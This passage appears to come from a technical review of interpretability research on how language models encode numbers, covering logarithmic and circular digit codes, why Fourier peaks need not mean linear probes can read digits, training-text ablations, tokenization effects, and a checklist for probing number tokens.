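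Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025), in *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, asked six models to rate the similarity of every pair of numbers from 0 to 999. Logarithmic distance explained about 61 percent of the variance in the ratings. Adding edit distance, the number of digits one must change, insert or delete to turn one number into the other, raised this to 73 percent. The ratings come from the models' answers, so they don't show how either table stores numbers. But edit distance is a confound in tests for circles, because 137 and 147 share a last digit and are also only one edit apart. Comparing 137 with 138 and with 132 can separate edit distance from distance on a circle of last digits, because both numbers are one edit from 137 but 138 is much closer on the circle.

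A single vector can contain several codes. Suppose one coordinate is log₂ n and two others form a circle of period 10. Over 1 to 999, the first coordinate has a variance of about 2 and the others 0.5 each, so the first principal component is the logarithmic scale. A regression can recover log₂ n and a classifier can recover the last digit, both perfectly. Studies will therefore report a logarithmic scale if they measure overall distances and a circle if they examine digits. Kantamneni and Tegmark's fits directly show such a mixture, with a linear coordinate instead of a logarithmic one.

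### Fourier peaks that no probe can use

Researchers often look for circles with a Fourier transform, which measures how strongly the vectors vary at each period. If e(n) is the vector for n, and there are N numbers, the power at period T is

‖F_(1/T)‖², where F_ν = (1/√N) Σ_n e(n) exp(−2πiνn)

Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, found peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in every system they examined, including transformers, other kinds of language model and older word vectors. The same peaks appeared when they replaced each token's vector with a single number, its frequency in the training text.

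Round numbers explain why frequency has peaks. Suppose the code for n is 1 if n ends in zero and 0 otherwise. Over the numbers 0 to 999, this code has equally strong peaks at periods 10, 5, 3.33, 2.5 and 2. But it is the same for all last digits from 1 to 9, so no classifier can use it to identify the last digit with more than 20 percent accuracy.

Their theorem makes the gap between peaks and digits precise. It concerns Φ_T, the total power at the frequencies 1/T, 2/T, …, (T − 1)/T. They prove that if the numbers are sorted into T classes by their remainder after division by T, Φ_T/N equals the variance of the class averages. The peaks therefore measure how far apart the averages are, but not how much the numbers within each class vary.

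If Φ_T is zero, the best-fitting logistic regression, which is the paper's probe, can do no better than chance, because identical class averages make zero weights optimal. The theorem as stated covers every linear probe, but some linear classifiers can do better. If the codes for 0, 2 and 4 are 0, 0 and 3, and the codes for 1, 3 and 5 are all 1, both averages are 1 and Φ_2 is zero. Yet a threshold at 0.5 classifies five of the six numbers correctly.

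The other half of the theorem says that even a very large Φ_T doesn't guarantee that a linear probe can beat chance by any useful amount. The proof gives each number a single coordinate:

e(n) = A (n mod T) + B ⌊n/T⌋

where ⌊n/T⌋ is n/T rounded down. Take T = 10, A = 5 and the numbers 0 to 999. If B is 0.03, all the numbers ending in 0 lie between 0 and 3, those ending in 1 lie between 5 and 8, and so on, so a linear classifier makes no errors. If B is 50, the numbers lie in their ordinary order and the last digits repeat 0, 1, 2 up to 9 along the line. A linear classifier can only cut the line into ten intervals, so it gets at most 10.9 percent right. Φ_10 is the same in both cases because B shifts every class average equally.

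With more dimensions, how well the classes separate depends on whether the variation within them lies in the same directions as the differences between them. If the class averages have a variance of 1 along some direction, the classes are easy to separate when the variance within each class is 0.01 in that direction and overlap almost completely when it is 100, but the peak is equally high in both cases.

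Fu and colleagues observed this in several architectures with about 300 million parameters, which they trained on the same 10 billion tokens of text. The models tie W_E and W_U, so the results concern the shared table. They scored probes by Cohen's κ, which is 0 for guessing and 100 for perfect classification. Probes for the last digit scored 85 on a transformer but stayed at chance on an LSTM, an older recurrent design, although the LSTM had higher power at period 10. Along the best direction, the LSTM's ratio of variance between classes to variance within them was about a hundredth of the transformer's.

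This ratio isn't defined for the full vectors, because 1,000 numbers can't vary within ten classes along all 1,024 dimensions. It has to be computed in a smaller subspace, and its value depends on the subspace chosen, so the probe scores on held-out numbers are stronger evidence. Adding residual connections to the LSTM raised its score to 39, so recurrence alone doesn't prevent a model from learning the digits.

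Changing the training text showed what the transformer learns the digits from:

| Training text | κ for the last digit |
|---|---|
| Original | 85.4 |
| At most 8, 2 or 1 numbers visible together | 77.2, 53.0, 45.0 |
| Context of 64, 8, 4 or 2 tokens | 72.0, 51.7, 47.4, 40.6 |
| Numbers replaced by a sequence from other documents | 28.8 |
| Each number redrawn at random, with the same overall frequencies | about 0 |

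All these models had nearly the same Fourier peaks. How often each number occurs is therefore enough to produce the peaks, but the digits require information about the words and numbers that occur near each number. This weakens the evidence from Štefánik and colleagues that different models have the same strongest Fourier frequencies, but not their probe results.

Larger models pass the probe test for the periods that match decimal digits, and some pass it for others:

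| κ on token vectors | n mod 2 | n mod 3 | n mod 7 | n mod 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 99.4 | −3.5 | −9.4 | 99.9 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 100.0 | 34.3 | −7.1 | 99.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 100.0 | 99.8 | −10.2 | 100.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100.0 | 98.8 | 84.4 | 99.9 |

Negative values mean performance slightly worse than guessing. A number's last digit doesn't determine its remainder after division by 3 or 7, so the results for DeepSeek-V3 are hard to attribute to round numbers.

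Fu and colleagues also probed hidden states for numbers up to 999,999, which take two or three tokens. Scores for n mod 10 stayed near 100, which they take as a sign that models carry information from one token to the next. But the last token always contains the last digit, so n mod 10 doesn't require information from earlier tokens. In a Llama 3 model, the last token of a six-digit number also gives n mod 1,000. The remainder after division by 7 depends on the whole number, and probes for it stayed at chance.

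Tokenization can also determine whether the digits appear. Transformers trained only on addition of numbers with up to nine digits learned the digits almost perfectly when each token held three digits. Every output token is then a sum modulo 1,000, with a possible carry. When all the numbers and sums fitted into single tokens, the probes stayed near chance. Training on six-digit addition with two tokenizers gave the same contrast. However, the tokenizer with six-digit tokens has about a million number tokens instead of a thousand, so each one gets much less training.

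### Testing a model's number tokens

1. Check the tokenizer. Llama 3 has one token for each integer up to 999, and GPT-J for each up to 361 with a leading space. If the tokenizer splits numbers into digits, as Gemma's does, neither table has a row for 42, and only hidden states can represent it.
2. As with words, test both tables of an untied model. For hidden states, use ordinary sentences as well as arithmetic prompts.
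3. Fit several probes to the same numbers: a linear regression for n, another for log n, a linear classifier for each digit, and a sinusoidal probe. Report both the variance explained and the share of exact answers.
4. Hold out a whole range, such as 800 to 999, as well as random numbers. A probe that works only on random held-out numbers may be interpolating between neighbours. Include numbers with every last digit, or circles will be invisible.
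5. Run the same probes on token frequency and the number of digits alone. Cacioli's control also included nouns with the same frequencies as the numbers, which can show whether an apparent number line depends on numerical meaning.
6. Treat a Fourier peak as a reason to train a classifier for that period, not as evidence that the classifier will work.
7. Edit the hidden state and run the remaining layers. Moving the last digit one step around its circle should change 42 to 43, or 49 to 40 if the model stores the digits separately. Besides the usual random edits, use a circle fitted to shuffled numbers as a control.
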